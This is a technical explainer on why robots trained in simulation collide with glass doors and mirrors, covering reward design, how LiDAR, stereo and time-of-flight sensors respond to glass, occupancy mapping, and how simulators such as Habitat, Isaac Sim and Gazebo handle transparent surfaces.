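# Why robots trained in simulation run into glass and other obstacles their simulators lack, and how to trace the cause

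## How robots are trained in simulation, and what a simulator can leave out

A robot that finds its own way through a building runs a navigation policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movement commands and usually is or contains a neural network. Researchers often train these policies in a simulator, software that computes what a robot would sense and how it would move in a virtual building, and then copy them onto a real robot. Many policies behave worse on the real robot. Roboticists call this difference in behaviour, together with the mismatches between the simulator and the real world that cause it, the sim-to-real gap.

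Glass is the clearest example of what a simulator can leave out, because a glass door blocks a robot but the robot's distance sensors often measure straight through it. Most of these sensors are depth cameras or LiDAR scanners. A depth camera gives a distance for every pixel of an image, usually by matching two infrared views of the scene. A LiDAR scanner measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If the simulator contained no glass, or produced the same sensor readings for glass as for plaster, training did not prepare the policy for a real glass door.

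### The training loop

Training works by trial and error. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as a depth image plus the direction and distance of the goal, and outputs an action, such as "forward 25 cm". The simulator moves the virtual robot, then computes the next observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many runs, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely.

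*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes a small vehicle that drives by camera and is trained with a points-based reward. The vehicle earns 100 points for coming within a metre of its target and 30 points for every metre it gets closer. It loses 0.05 points per time step and 50 points if the simulator detects physical contact. A run that closes ten metres in 200 steps and arrives earns 300 + 100 − 10 = 390 points, not counting a further term for smooth driving. If training goes well, the vehicle learns to steer around walls without being programmed to, because steering around them scores better than hitting them.

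A survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, gives the formal version. A state s describes the robot and everything around it. A transition function T gives the next state after an action a, an observation model O gives the sensor readings in each state, and a reward function R gives the score. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

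Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The real world has its own T and its own O. The survey measures the sim-to-real gap mainly by how far the simulated T departs from the real one (the dynamics gap) and how far the simulated O departs from the real one (the perception gap). Glass can go wrong in both, since O determines what the sensor returns at the pane and T determines whether the pane stops the robot.

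Robots are trained in simulation mostly because it is much faster than training them in the real world. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years of driving at one second per step, in under three days on 64 graphics processors. In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) cut the time much further by simulating only a flat floor plan, without images or a 3D scene. On one consumer graphics card, their fastest algorithm took an average of 17 to 33 seconds, depending on the robot, to reach 100 consecutive successful training runs. *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat* (Rosano, Furnari and colleagues, 2020) notes that collecting the experience on a physical robot is slow and expensive. Somebody also has to watch a physical robot throughout, and an untrained policy constantly drives into things,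 which does no damage in simulation.

### What simulation contributed to the robot

Robots developed with a simulator can hit glass for different reasons, because developers use simulation in different ways.

An end-to-end policy uses a single network to map sensor readings to movement commands. *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained for 200 million steps in 800 scanned interiors inside Habitat, a widely used indoor simulator. The network receives a colour image, a scan of distances around the robot, estimates of its own position and the location of the goal. Three times a second it picks one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed. Its training in the simulator almost entirely determines how such a network responds to an obstacle and which sensors it uses. NAVER LABS Europe, where this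 group works, found that its policy ignored the colour camera and relied on the distance scan. When the researchers forced the network to use the camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but its performance on the real robot fell to zero. So a robot's camera may capture the handle and frame of a glass door while its policy uses neither. Such a robot does not necessarily drive into every pane. In one demonstration that NAVER LABS Europe describes, the robot tried a detour, found no way through some glass panels and turned back.

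A modular system has separate parts, typically for detecting objects, building a map, deciding where to explore and planning a path. Engineers may train some of these parts and write the others by hand. The map is often an occupancy map, a grid that marks each patch of floor as free, blocked or unknown. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested a modular system in which only the exploration part was trained in simulation. A conventional planner steered the robot around whatever the depth camera had put on the map. They ran the system through 60 searches for household objects in six real homes, alongside an end-to-end policy. The modular system's success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal under the stated rules, was 81% in simulation and 90% in the homes. The end-to-end policy's rate fell from 77% in simulation to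 23% in the homes, which they attribute to the difference between simulated and real images.

The fall from 77% to 23% compares two different networks, though. The variant that scored 77% in simulation reached no goals in ten runs in a real home, and the one tested in all six homes had scored only 48% in simulation. The modular system's failures are more relevant to glass. Five of its six real-world failures came from the depth sensor, some of them from reflections in mirrors and televisions. Training did not cause these five failures, but the simulated benchmark did not reveal them because it assumed perfect depth.

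Other systems use a simulator only for development or benchmarking. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) installed an object-search method that had been evaluated on 2,000 simulated episodes on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Software flattens the depth camera's output into a laser-style scan, builds an occupancy map from the scan and passes the map to a standard path planner. None of these steps was trained in simulation to avoid obstacles, so retraining in a better simulator would not have fixed the problem when Spot headed for a glass wall, as it did in two of the 66 trials.

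A robot that was never trained in simulation can also fail this way. Bono and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional planner whose map came from a LiDAR that scans at a single height. A stool was too thin at that height for the LiDAR to detect, so the robot hit it and dragged it away. Anyone who blames a collision on simulated training first needs to know whether the part that failed was trained in simulation.

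They also need to know how each study defined success. Wijmans and colleagues required the robot to stop within 0.2 metres of a coordinate, while Gervet and colleagues required it to stop within a metre of the object and allowed up to 20 collisions on the way. In the comparison with the conventional planner, the planner succeeded in 80% of trials and the learned policy in 55%, but the planner collided much more often. The measure did not count collisions, so a robot could bump a glass door several times and still be recorded as successful.

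### What a simulated obstacle needs

Suppose a virtual corridor should have a glass door across it. For that door to teach a policy anything about avoiding glass, the simulator has to supply four things:

- a shape, so that the pane exists somewhere in the scene;
- a sensor response, so that the readings near the pane resemble those of a real sensor near real glass;
- a contact response, so that the robot cannot pass through;
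- a consequence, so that touching the pane changes the reward or ends the run.

Any of these can be missing while the other three are in order.

If a glass door has no collision shape in the simulator, the corridor contains only a door frame and air, so the robot drives through and is rewarded for its progress. Aljalbout and colleagues note that developers use clean layouts and low-resolution models of buildings to save computation, which also leaves out many fine structures.

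An incorrectly simulated sensor response is harder to notice. Simulators such as Habitat compute depth from the scene's 3D geometry and, according to the same survey, typically assume an ideal measurement. A glass pane included in that geometry therefore appears as a flat surface at exactly the right distance. The policy easily learns to stop for it and does well in every simulator test. But it relies on a depth reading that a real camera often fails to produce.

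A simulator can get the contact response wrong even when its sensors detect the obstacle, because many simulators keep two sets of surfaces. They draw the scene from the visual geometry and check for collisions against the collision geometry, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as a simplified stand-in made of boxes, spheres or convex pieces. If a developer adds a glass door only to the visual geometry, the simulated sensors detect it but the robot passes through it. Even when the door is solid, the contact may be modelled crudely. Bono and colleagues note that most work in Habitat-like simulators moves the robot by "teleportation" from one position to the next, with no mass, inertia or friction. A simulator can also leave out the real robot's safety software. The robot at NAVER LABS Europe has a software bumper that slows or stops it close to objects. When the simulator lacked this bumper,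 the robot hesitated and backtracked at real doorways, and adding the bumper to the simulator made the driving much smoother.

Wang and colleagues use one occupancy map for both sensing and contact, so whatever blocks a simulated laser beam also blocks the robot. A door in this simulator is therefore either fully visible and solid or absent. The simulator cannot represent the danger of real glass, which can be solid but invisible to the laser. Their program also assigns the maximum range to any beam that returns no valid hit, so if a real pane returned nothing, the policy would receive the same input as for open floor.

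That leaves the consequence, which depends on whoever wrote the reward. Four of the policies above put very different prices on a collision:

| Policy | Reward for reaching the goal | Penalty for a collision | Penalty as a share of the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | 2.5, less for detours | none | 0% |
| Bono and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.1 each time; the run continues | 4% |
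| *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Without a collision penalty, a robot pressed against a pane of glass loses only 0.01 points per step and the reward for the progress it fails to make. This reward scheme was enough for the policy of Wijmans and colleagues to reach all but about one in a thousand goals in simulation. But it gives the policy little reason to avoid a scrape that looks harmless.

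Some rewards have a separate penalty for each type of collision. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) uses eight, one for each pairing of the dog or its handler with a wall, an obstacle, a pedestrian or ground that is not road. Hitting a glass door would be penalized only if someone had entered the door in the simulator as a wall or an obstacle. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a policy that already works, the collision penalty depends on the depth image. At each step, the program builds an occupancy map from the current image, scores 16 candidate paths against it, and penalizes those that cross blocked cells. If a fault in the sensor response leaves a glass pane out of the image, the pane is also missing from the map, and a path through it incurs no collision penalty, even if the pane is solid in the simulator.

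### Missing objects and noise

More training often helps a policy handle noise. If a simulator adds random error to its readings, the policy sees new examples at every step, and over millions of steps it can learn to keep a margin. Bono and colleagues trained a policy this way, with error added to the robot's estimates of its own position. Additional training also keeps helping for a long time. The policy trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached 90% of its peak performance after 100 million steps and was still improving at a billion.

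Training maximizes the average total reward over the situations the simulator can generate. If none of them contains a glass door, the robot's behaviour at glass doors does not affect that average. Two policies that are identical except that one brakes for glass and the other accelerates will therefore get the same score, even after 2.5 billion training steps.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driving simulator that has no ambulances. A car trained in it will keep driving confidently when a real ambulance approaches. In their analysis, the trouble arises when several real situations look the same to the policy but call for different actions. The policy then cannot learn to act well in all of them, "regardless of the quantity of simulation-based training experience". This conclusion follows from logic and needs no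 experiment, though they tested their method for finding such blind spots only on two simple games and not on robots. A depth camera that measures through a glass door creates this situation, because it gives the same reading as an open doorway, where driving on was correct in training.

A colour image might well distinguish a closed glass door from an open doorway, by the handle or the frame, but training in a simulator without glass doesn't teach the policy to use those cues. Ramakrishnan and colleagues get the missing information from outside the simulator, from a person who demonstrates the task or corrects the policy as it acts in the real environment.

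Domain randomization varies the simulator's appearance, noise or physics during training so that the policy tolerates differences between simulation and reality. It helps only if the variations include the difference that matters. As Aljalbout and colleagues observe, many simulators use bell-curve noise of constant width, whereas the errors of real depth sensors depend on the surface and include structured patches of missing data. A pane that lets the light through can give the same wrong distance on every approach. For example, a glass door one metre away may register as ten metres of open space, an error that random scatter of a few centimetres around the true distance will never reproduce.

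## Predicting what a robot's sensors report at glass and mirrors

A distance sensor pointed at a glass door may return the distance to the door, the distance to something else, or no distance at all. The outcome depends mostly on how much light the glass reflects and in what direction, so an engineer can usually predict it before the robot moves. Most of the arithmetic below assumes that the robot is 1.5 metres from a clean pane and 4 metres from a painted wall behind it.

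### How much light a pane reflects

When light meets a glass surface head-on, the surface reflects a fraction

R = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

where n is the refractive index, the factor by which glass slows light. Window glass has an n of about 1.5, so R = (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, or 4%. A pane has two surfaces and reflects about 8%. The other 92% passes through, scatters off the wall and crosses the pane again on its way back. Ignoring absorption in the glass, the returning light keeps 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, of the strength it would have without the pane. The wall is therefore almost as easy to measure as if the door stood open. Tinted and coated panes can absorb or reflect much more, so the 85% applies only to plain clear glass.

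The 8% that the pane reflects rarely gets back to the sensor, because clean glass reflects light in a single direction, as a mirror does. Plaster scatters light in every direction, so some of it always returns to the sensor. If a beam meets a pane a distance D away at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the reflection passes 2D tan θ to the side of the sensor. At 1.5 metres, that is 5 cm for an angle of one degree and 26 cm for five degrees. Either is enough to miss a small lens beside the light source.

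Glass also reflects more at shallow angles. The general form of the same equation gives a reflectance of about 15% for light hitting a pane at 60 degrees from the perpendicular and just over half at 80 degrees. So when a robot drives alongside a glass wall, the glass acts as a fairly good mirror for its forward-facing sensors.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out pulses in a fan, and a glass pane returns only the few that hit it almost perpendicularly. A pane can send back up to 8% of a perpendicular pulse. By comparison, a matte wall that reflects half the light returns only about three millionths of a pulse to a lens 2 cm wide at 4 metres, because it scatters most of that light elsewhere. A pane may therefore produce the brightest return in a scan at one angle and no return a few degrees away.

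Słomiany, Dybała and colleagues (2026), in *Material Identification of Scanned Objects*, measured this pattern on a bench. They placed a 7 mm glass pane, a polished steel plate and white cardboard in front of a Hokuyo UTM-30LX laser scanner and recorded 1,000 scans every 10 cm from 0.5 to 5.6 metres. The glass gave the strongest return when the beam hit it nearly perpendicularly, but the signal dropped to almost nothing as the angle moved away from perpendicular. The steel's return also peaked, while the cardboard's faded gradually. All three returned less light at greater distances. Aljalbout and colleagues list this dependence on angle and material among the effects that are hard to reproduce in LiDAR simulators.

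The samples always faced the scanner and stayed the same size, so the beams hit them at a narrower range of angles as the distance grew, and the experiment did not cover a pane seen obliquely from several metres away. Słomiany and colleagues also built a classifier that recognized 98.8% of the glass readings in their test data. But their program first discards readings outside the scanner's range, so the 98.8% excludes beams that detected nothing, which matter most for a collision.

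One pulse can also produce several returns. *Mapping with Reflection* (Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger, 2019) describes three: one from the pane, one from an object behind it, and one from an object in front of it that the pulse reached by bouncing off the glass. The scanner used in the paper, a Velodyne HDL-32E, reports at most two returns per pulse, the strongest and the last. In one example, the reflected object gives the strongest return and the object behind the pane gives the last, so the scanner drops the pane's return. A scanner set to report only the last return omits the pane whenever it can measure something behind the glass.

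The two-return setting can still help detect glass. The pane is always the nearest of the three, so a beam whose strongest and last returns differ has probably hit glass. Zhao and colleagues list fog, smoke and beams that clip the edge of an object as exceptions. More expensive scanners also have trouble with glass. *GRAR* (2026) describes the same sparse, fragmented or missing points on glass in scans from stationary surveying instruments.

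### Stereo depth cameras

An active stereo camera, the usual kind of depth camera, projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene, and software searches for the same patch of dots in its two images. The patch shifts between the images by d pixels, its disparity, and its distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 420 pixels and B = 50 mm, a surface at 1.5 metres has a disparity of 420 × 0.05 / 1.5 = 14 pixels, and a surface at 4 metres has a disparity of 5.25 pixels.

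The software can match only what appears in the images. A clean pane has no markings, and most of the projected light passes through it and lands on the wall. Both images therefore show the dots on the wall, with their positions differing by 5.25 pixels between the images, and the camera returns 4 metres. This is a reading through glass, meaning the distance to what is behind the pane instead of to the pane. The glass makes the wall appear closer by only about a third of the pane's thickness, or 2 mm for a 6 mm pane. The software can find a match at 14 pixels only where something on the door scatters light, such as a sticker, a smear, the handle or the frame.

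Sometimes neither match succeeds, and the result is a missing reading, a pixel for which the sensor returns no distance. The wall may be too far away for the dots to show up, or sunlight may wash them out on a wall with no texture of its own. The robot's own reflection can also interfere. It appears 3 metres away, with a shift of 7 pixels, on top of the wall, which has a shift of 5.25 pixels. A single patch then contains two shifts, and matching software commonly rejects a patch when two candidates fit about equally well.

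Researchers disagree about whether depth cameras typically return no reading at glass or a wrong distance. In the tests in *Dex-NeRF* (2021), an Intel RealSense camera failed to compute depth for most transparent objects and often left blank regions there, and turning its dot projector on or off made no visible difference. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes missing readings to mirrors and metal, and wrong distances to glass and plastic. The shape of the glass probably explains part of the disagreement. *Dex-NeRF* concerns objects that a robot arm can pick up, and curved glass distorts the background differently for each of the camera's lenses, whereas a flat pane distorts it so little that the background still matches between the two images.

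A large pane of glass can make a sensor return mostly zeros or missing values, or wrong distances that look valid. The correction method in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) works in the first case but fails when wrong distances fill most of the image, because nothing marks them as wrong.

The frame is often the only part of a glass door that a stereo camera measures correctly, and it leaves the image as the robot gets close. With the focal length above, an image 848 pixels wide covers a width of 3 metres at a distance of 1.5 metres, but only 0.8 metres at 0.4 metres. If the robot heads for the middle of a door 90 cm wide, both sides of the frame leave the image about 45 cm before contact.

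### Time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera lights the whole scene and measures how long the light takes to return to each pixel. Like LiDAR, direct time-of-flight cameras time a pulse, and they fail in the same way. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues, 2022) compared several depth cameras against precise 3D models of rooms and household objects. On transparent objects, the direct time-of-flight camera gave roughly the distance to the background.

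They found that surface material affects stereo cameras less, because these match images instead of timing a reflected signal. This may not carry over to glass doors, because the transparent objects they used were small household items. When a flat pane stands in front of a well-textured wall, a stereo camera cleanly matches the wall instead of the glass.

Indirect time-of-flight cameras emit light whose brightness rises and falls millions of times a second, and calculate distance from the delay of the returning wave. At 20 million cycles a second, a delay of one full cycle corresponds to a distance of 7.5 metres. If a pixel receives some light from dust on a glass pane at 1.5 metres and three times as much from the wall behind it at 4 metres, the two waves add up to a single wave with a delay in between. The camera then returns a distance of 3.6 metres, which is in the empty space between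 the pane and the wall.

When a time-of-flight camera faces a pane almost squarely, a small bright spot appears at the pane's true distance, and the glass around it registers as empty space. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, use this spot to detect glass from a 280-gram drone. They carried the drone towards a pane by hand and measured recall, the share of real instances that the program detects:

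| Approach | Nothing behind the pane | Objects behind the pane |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 96% | 80% |
| At 5 degrees | 83% | 41% |

These figures measure the camera together with the spot-finding program and an ultrasonic sensor that assists it. Even so, a turn of five degrees halved the recall when objects were behind the glass.

Special hardware can detect glass over a wider range of angles. *Polarization structured light 3D depth image sensor for scenes with reflective surfaces* reports that a sensor built for such surfaces works on glass up to 45 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up or down. At these limits, however, the sensor measured only 2% as many points as it did head-on. If the glass were perfectly smooth, the sensor would receive light only from a patch the size of its emitter. Dirt particles enlarge this patch, so a freshly cleaned door is harder to detect than a dusty one.

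### Mirrors

A mirror reflects most of the light that reaches it, and objects behind it don't affect the reading. If a mirror is 2 metres from the sensor and reflects its light onto an object 3 metres in front of the mirror, the light travels 5 metres to the object and returns the same way. A LiDAR or time-of-flight camera therefore reports a distance of 5 metres in the direction of the mirror, so a phantom object appears 3 metres behind the mirror.

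A stereo camera also reports 5 metres, because its images show the reflected object, which has a disparity of 4.2 pixels. A mark on the mirror's surface would have a disparity of 10.5 pixels. Comparing the three kinds of sensor will not expose the error, because all three report the same wrong distance. If the reflected light reaches nothing within range, all three may give a missing reading.

The robot's reflection appears at 4 metres. For every metre the robot drives forward, the reflection comes 2 metres closer, so software that tracks moving obstacles may detect something approaching at twice the robot's speed.

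Measurements on a real mirror fit this account. In *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022), a laser scanner measured a scene with a flat mirror about 2 metres away. The ordinary distance calculation assumes that light bounced once, so it correctly placed only the returns that had bounced once.

### Ultrasound, bumpers and colour cameras

Ultrasonic sensors time an echo of sound instead of light. Glass is so much denser and stiffer than air that a pane or mirror reflects more than 99.9% of the sound. A sensor facing either one squarely should return the true distance, 1.5 metres for the pane and 2 metres for the mirror. It is less reliable at an angle, because glass is very smooth compared with the sound's wavelength (8 mm at 42 kHz, a common frequency for these sensors) and so reflects the sound away in one direction. The sensor's wide beam partly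 compensates for this.

Few measurements show how well this works on a robot. Hopkins and colleagues gave their drone an ultrasonic sensor with a range of 5 metres, and their program ignored any camera measurement farther away than the ultrasonic reading. With objects behind the pane, switching this filter off reduced recall from 80% to 66% when the drone faced the pane head-on. At five degrees, recall was 41% with or without the filter.

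A bumper switch responds to glass as it does to anything else, but only on contact. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from 0.5 m/s needs 12.5 cm to stop. If its bumper gives way by 2 cm, the switch can prevent a hard impact only below 0.2 m/s. A software bumper like the one on the NAVER LABS Europe robot acts before contact, but it needs distance readings, so it will probably not stop a robot at a pane that its distance sensors miss.

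A colour camera facing a pane of glass records about 92% of the light from the scene behind the pane, plus 8% of the light from the scene in front, which the glass reflects. At noon, if the street outside is ten times as bright as the lobby, the reflection makes up less than 1% of the image, and a glass door can look like an open doorway. In the evening, if the lobby is a hundred times as bright as the street, the reflection is almost nine times as strong as the view through the glass, and the same door can look like a mirror.

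Glass can often be detected in colour images, so Słomiany and colleagues go too far in calling it "effectively invisible" to colour cameras. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested SAM3, a general-purpose program for outlining objects in images, on two collections of glass photographs, and its recall was about 90% on both. It presumably uses frames, reflections and surroundings as well as the pane. The image is still a poor guide to how far away the glass is because, as Guo, Lin and colleagues point out, a camera aimed at a pane mostly records what is behind it or reflected in it.

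### From the reading to the map

A missing reading can stop a robot or send it into the glass, depending on how the software stores it. Depth images often use zero. Liang and colleagues, for example, describe a real depth image as

D = (1 − M)(D₀ + E)

where D₀ is the true depth, E is the measurement error, and M is 1 for a missing pixel and 0 for any other. Every missing pixel therefore becomes 0. If the next program treats 0 as a distance, an obstacle appears to touch the lens and the robot may refuse to move. If the program substitutes the maximum range, as the simulator by Wang and colleagues does, the pane turns into open floor. If it stores the pixel as unknown, the outcome depends on whether the path planner may cross unknown ground.

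Filters can fill in missing depth readings before any other program can use the gaps as a warning. In *Physics perception in sloshing scenes with guaranteed thermodynamic consistency* (2021), a RealSense D415 camera pointed at a glass of liquid left holes in the depth image, which a hole-filling filter then filled. Such filters typically copy or blend neighbouring distances. Suppose a glass door's frame is 1.5 metres away and the wall behind it is 4 metres away. Filling the hole with the frame's distance would put the pane in roughly the right place, but using the wall's distance would make the depth image miss the pane.

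In *DAWN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) count six types of filter in the standard software for the RealSense D435i camera, with 12 to 24 interdependent settings, and note that published work seldom gives these settings. So two robots with the same camera may get different readings at the same door. An engineer has to switch the filters off to find out what the camera itself measures, as Choi, Kim and colleagues did on their four-legged robot.

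A pane can disappear from an occupancy map even when some beams detect it correctly, because each beam affects every cell it crosses. A typical mapping program raises a cell's score when a beam ends there and lowers it when a beam passes through. Suppose a hit adds 0.85 and a pass subtracts 0.4. If 5 of 100 beams return from the pane and 95 return from the wall behind it, the pane's cell scores 5 × 0.85 − 95 × 0.4 = −33.75, and the program marks the cell as free. The pane would have to return about a third of the beams to stay on the map. Some programs ignore beams that return nothing, while others use them to clear every cell out to the maximum range, including the pane's.

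Tibebu, Roche and colleagues (2021), in *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping*, trace the problem to the method's assumption that an object is detectable from any angle. They scanned an office with a Velodyne VLP-16 3 metres from a glass wall and got unwanted points from objects on the far side. Słomiany and colleagues explain that the few returns from the glass itself come from a different part of the pane each time the robot moves, so mapping software may reject them as passing disturbances.

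*Metrics for the Evaluation of localisation Robustness* (2019) describes a LiDAR map made for self-driving cars in which the panes of glass buildings registered as empty space and the dividers between the panes as poles. An indoor planner using such a map could route a robot between two poles and into the glass.

The table gives the readings to expect from plain clear glass and an ordinary mirror. The glass is 1.5 metres away with a wall behind it at 4 metres, and the mirror is 2 metres away with an object 3 metres in front of it. The last column assumes a map that clears the cells a beam passes through.

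| Sensor | Surface | Likely reading | Map entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Pane, almost perpendicular | 1.5 m, or 4 m if the scanner keeps only the last return | Pane blocked at first; later beams may clear it |
| LiDAR | Pane, at an angle | 4 m | Pane free, wall blocked |
| LiDAR | Pane, at an angle, nothing in range behind it | Missing | Unknown, or free out to maximum range |
| Stereo camera | Clean pane, wall with visible dots or texture | 4 m | Pane free, wall blocked |
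| Stereo camera | Sticker, handle or frame | 1.5 m | Blocked at that spot only |
| Stereo camera | Pane with strong reflections, or a dark or distant background | Missing | Blocked, free or unknown, depending on how the software stores it |
| Direct time-of-flight camera | Clean pane | 1.5 m at a small spot if head-on; elsewhere 4 m or missing | Pane mostly free or unknown |
| Indirect time-of-flight camera | Dusty pane | Between 1.5 m and 4 m | Pane free, false obstacle behind it |
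| LiDAR, stereo or time-of-flight camera | Mirror showing the object | 5 m | Mirror free, phantom 3 m behind it |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Pane or mirror, almost perpendicular | 1.5 m or 2 m | Blocked |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Pane or mirror, at an angle | Unreliable; may be missing | Blocked, free or unknown |
| Bumper | Pane or mirror | Contact, no distance | Blocked, but only after the collision |
| Colour camera | Pane or mirror | An image, no distance | None, unless another program detects and places the surface |

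## Checking what the simulator renders and what it makes solid

Simulators rarely reproduce the readings that real sensors give at glass. A simulated pane may appear in the sensor data as a perfect wall, or not at all. Its visual and collision geometry can differ, so the sensor data doesn't show whether the pane blocks the robot.

### How a simulator computes a distance

A simulator stores a building as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. To produce a depth image, it usually draws the mesh the way a video game does. The graphics card works through the triangles and finds the pixels each one covers. For each pixel, it stores the distance to the nearest triangle found so far, and overwrites that distance if a later triangle is nearer. These distances are kept in a block of memory called the depth buffer, which holds the finished depth image after the last triangle is processed.

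Other simulators use ray casting. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis, 2025) describes a program for training drones that casts one ray per pixel or laser beam and finds where it first hits a triangle in the mesh. For a LiDAR, the program returns the distance along the ray. For a depth camera, it returns the distance from the image plane, which is shorter for any ray at an angle to the camera's axis. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 420 pixels and an image 848 pixels wide squarely faces a pane 1.5 metres away. The depth is 1.5 metres in every pixel, but a ray to the edge of the image travels 2.13 metres. Anyone comparing the two sensors has to convert one measure into the other, or a flat pane will seem curved.

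In their basic form, both methods return the first surface regardless of its material, so they measure a glass pane in the mesh at its true distance from every angle.

Kulkarni and colleagues reproduce one flaw of real stereo cameras. A nearby object can hide part of the background from one lens but not the other, so the camera can't match that part between its two images. Their program traces a ray from each point visible to the first lens towards the second, and marks the pixel as invalid if something blocks the ray. This produces missing readings beside a door frame but none on a glass pane.

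A depth buffer can also produce the opposite error, omitting a pane of glass that the colour image shows. Graphics programs commonly draw transparent surfaces without recording them in the depth buffer, so that objects behind them still show in the colour image. If a pane is 1.5 metres away and the wall behind it is 4 metres away, changing the pane's material from opaque to transparent may change the recorded depth from 1.5 metres to 4 metres at every angle. Neither setting reproduces the readings of a real LiDAR, which change with the angle.

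### Glass in Habitat, Isaac Sim and Gazebo

AI Habitat's *habitat-sim* lists a build of version 0.3.3 from 27 February 2026. Habitat can add noise to its ideal depth images, but the depth camera noise model documented in AI Habitat's *RedwoodDepthNoiseModel class* takes only the true depth image as input. It therefore adds the same kind of error to a glass pane as to a plaster wall at the same distance. The other models listed in AI Habitat's *habitat sim.sensors.noise models* add general noise, such as speckle or stray black and white pixels, and none is named for glass.

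The ray-traced LiDAR in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim can model returns from transparent and reflective surfaces, according to NVIDIA's *RTX Sensors*. NVIDIA's *Non-Visual Materials* explains that developers give each material a separate label for such sensors, for example "clear_glass", "frosted_glass" or "mirror". A pane without a label gets the default response even if it looks perfectly transparent on screen, because the LiDAR's response does not depend on a surface's appearance. The newest version of Isaac Sim in NVIDIA's *Release notes* is 6.2.0, from October 2026.

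user10687, in *RTX Lidar shows a transparent object in the Rviz visualization*, ran into this problem with an older release. An object made of OmniGlass, a see-through material, still appeared in the laser scan, and another see-through material made no difference. A reply on the forum explained that the LiDAR does not use the same material system as the rest of the renderer.

Getting a pane to behave as glass in a current version takes several steps:

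- The developer puts the exact label on the material that the pane uses, under the prefix that the simulator is set to read.
- The developer switches on the setting that enables these labels. It is off by default and, confusingly, still has "CSV" in its name.
- After any change to a label, the developer saves and reloads the scene.

In older releases, developers could list materials in a CSV file instead. Isaac Sim now ignores that file, according to NVIDIA's *RTX Sensor Non-Visual Materials*, so a scene that relied on it can lose its glass material settings after an upgrade.

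Even with correct labels, a simulated scanner may not detect glass the way a real one does. *How to set the parameters of RTX lidar?*, a forum thread about an older release, says to expect the first hit on the glass, with any further hits depending on the maximum number of returns. If version 6.2.0 still works this way, a simulated scanner limited to one return will measure a labelled pane as a wall, even at angles where a real scanner misses it.

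The labels apply to LiDAR, radar and acoustic sensors. For depth cameras, NVIDIA has switched Isaac Sim to a sensor model that includes some stereo-matching errors. The simulated camera may still not measure through a pane, so the camera needs its own test.

Gazebo is an open-source simulator that many developers use with the Robot Operating System (ROS). Its older version, Gazebo Classic, which its maintainers retired in January 2025, had two kinds of laser scanner. One cast rays at the collision geometry, and the other used the graphics card to draw the visual geometry. Switching between them could make a pane of glass appear or disappear from the scan even if the building stayed the same. Developers who have moved a project from Gazebo Classic to the newer Gazebo should therefore repeat any tests with glass.

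### How glass disappears from scanned buildings

Many simulated buildings are scans of real ones, and the scanner is itself an optical depth sensor. When it measures through a glass door, its software places the wall behind the door correctly but finds no surface at the pane. The software then merges readings from many positions into one mesh, and the readings through the pane can outweigh the few from the glass, as they do in an occupancy map. The finished mesh then has an empty door frame. A mirror leaves a false alcove in the wall, often with scattered fragments of the reflected room inside.

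The best measurements of this damage concern mirrors. In *Mirror3D*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2021) searched three collections of indoor scans, outlined the mirrors by hand and worked out each mirror's true position, starting from the depth readings around its edge. They found mirrors in 79 of the 90 homes in Matterport3D, a collection widely used in Habitat, and in about 23% of its panoramas. The true numbers may be higher, because software sorted the images by how likely they were to show a mirror, and the person checking them stopped once fewer than 5% of a batch showed one.

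Tan and colleagues then measured how far the recorded depth was from the corrected depth, in images that contain mirrors:

| Source of the depth | Error at mirrors | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, raw camera readings | 1.27 m | 0.02 m |
| Matterport3D, raw camera readings | 2.68 m | 0.96 m |
| Matterport3D, finished mesh | 0.66 m | 0 m, by definition |

The last row matters most for robots trained in these homes, because a simulator renders its depth images from the finished mesh. The mesh has zero error outside the mirrors only because Tan and colleagues used it as the reference there. The errors are root mean squares, which give large errors extra weight. An error of 0.66 metres could mean that every mirror pixel is off by 66 cm, or that 11% are off by 2 metres and the rest are correct. The second is worse for a robot because it means the mesh has deep holes in the wall.

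The mesh is about four times as accurate at mirrors as the raw readings. Tan and colleagues suspect that people marked some reflective and transparent surfaces by hand before the software built the mesh. If so, a glass door appears in the scan only if someone marked it, and the same collection may contain some homes with solid panes and others with empty frames. Even a marked pane is wrong, because it registers as a perfect wall.

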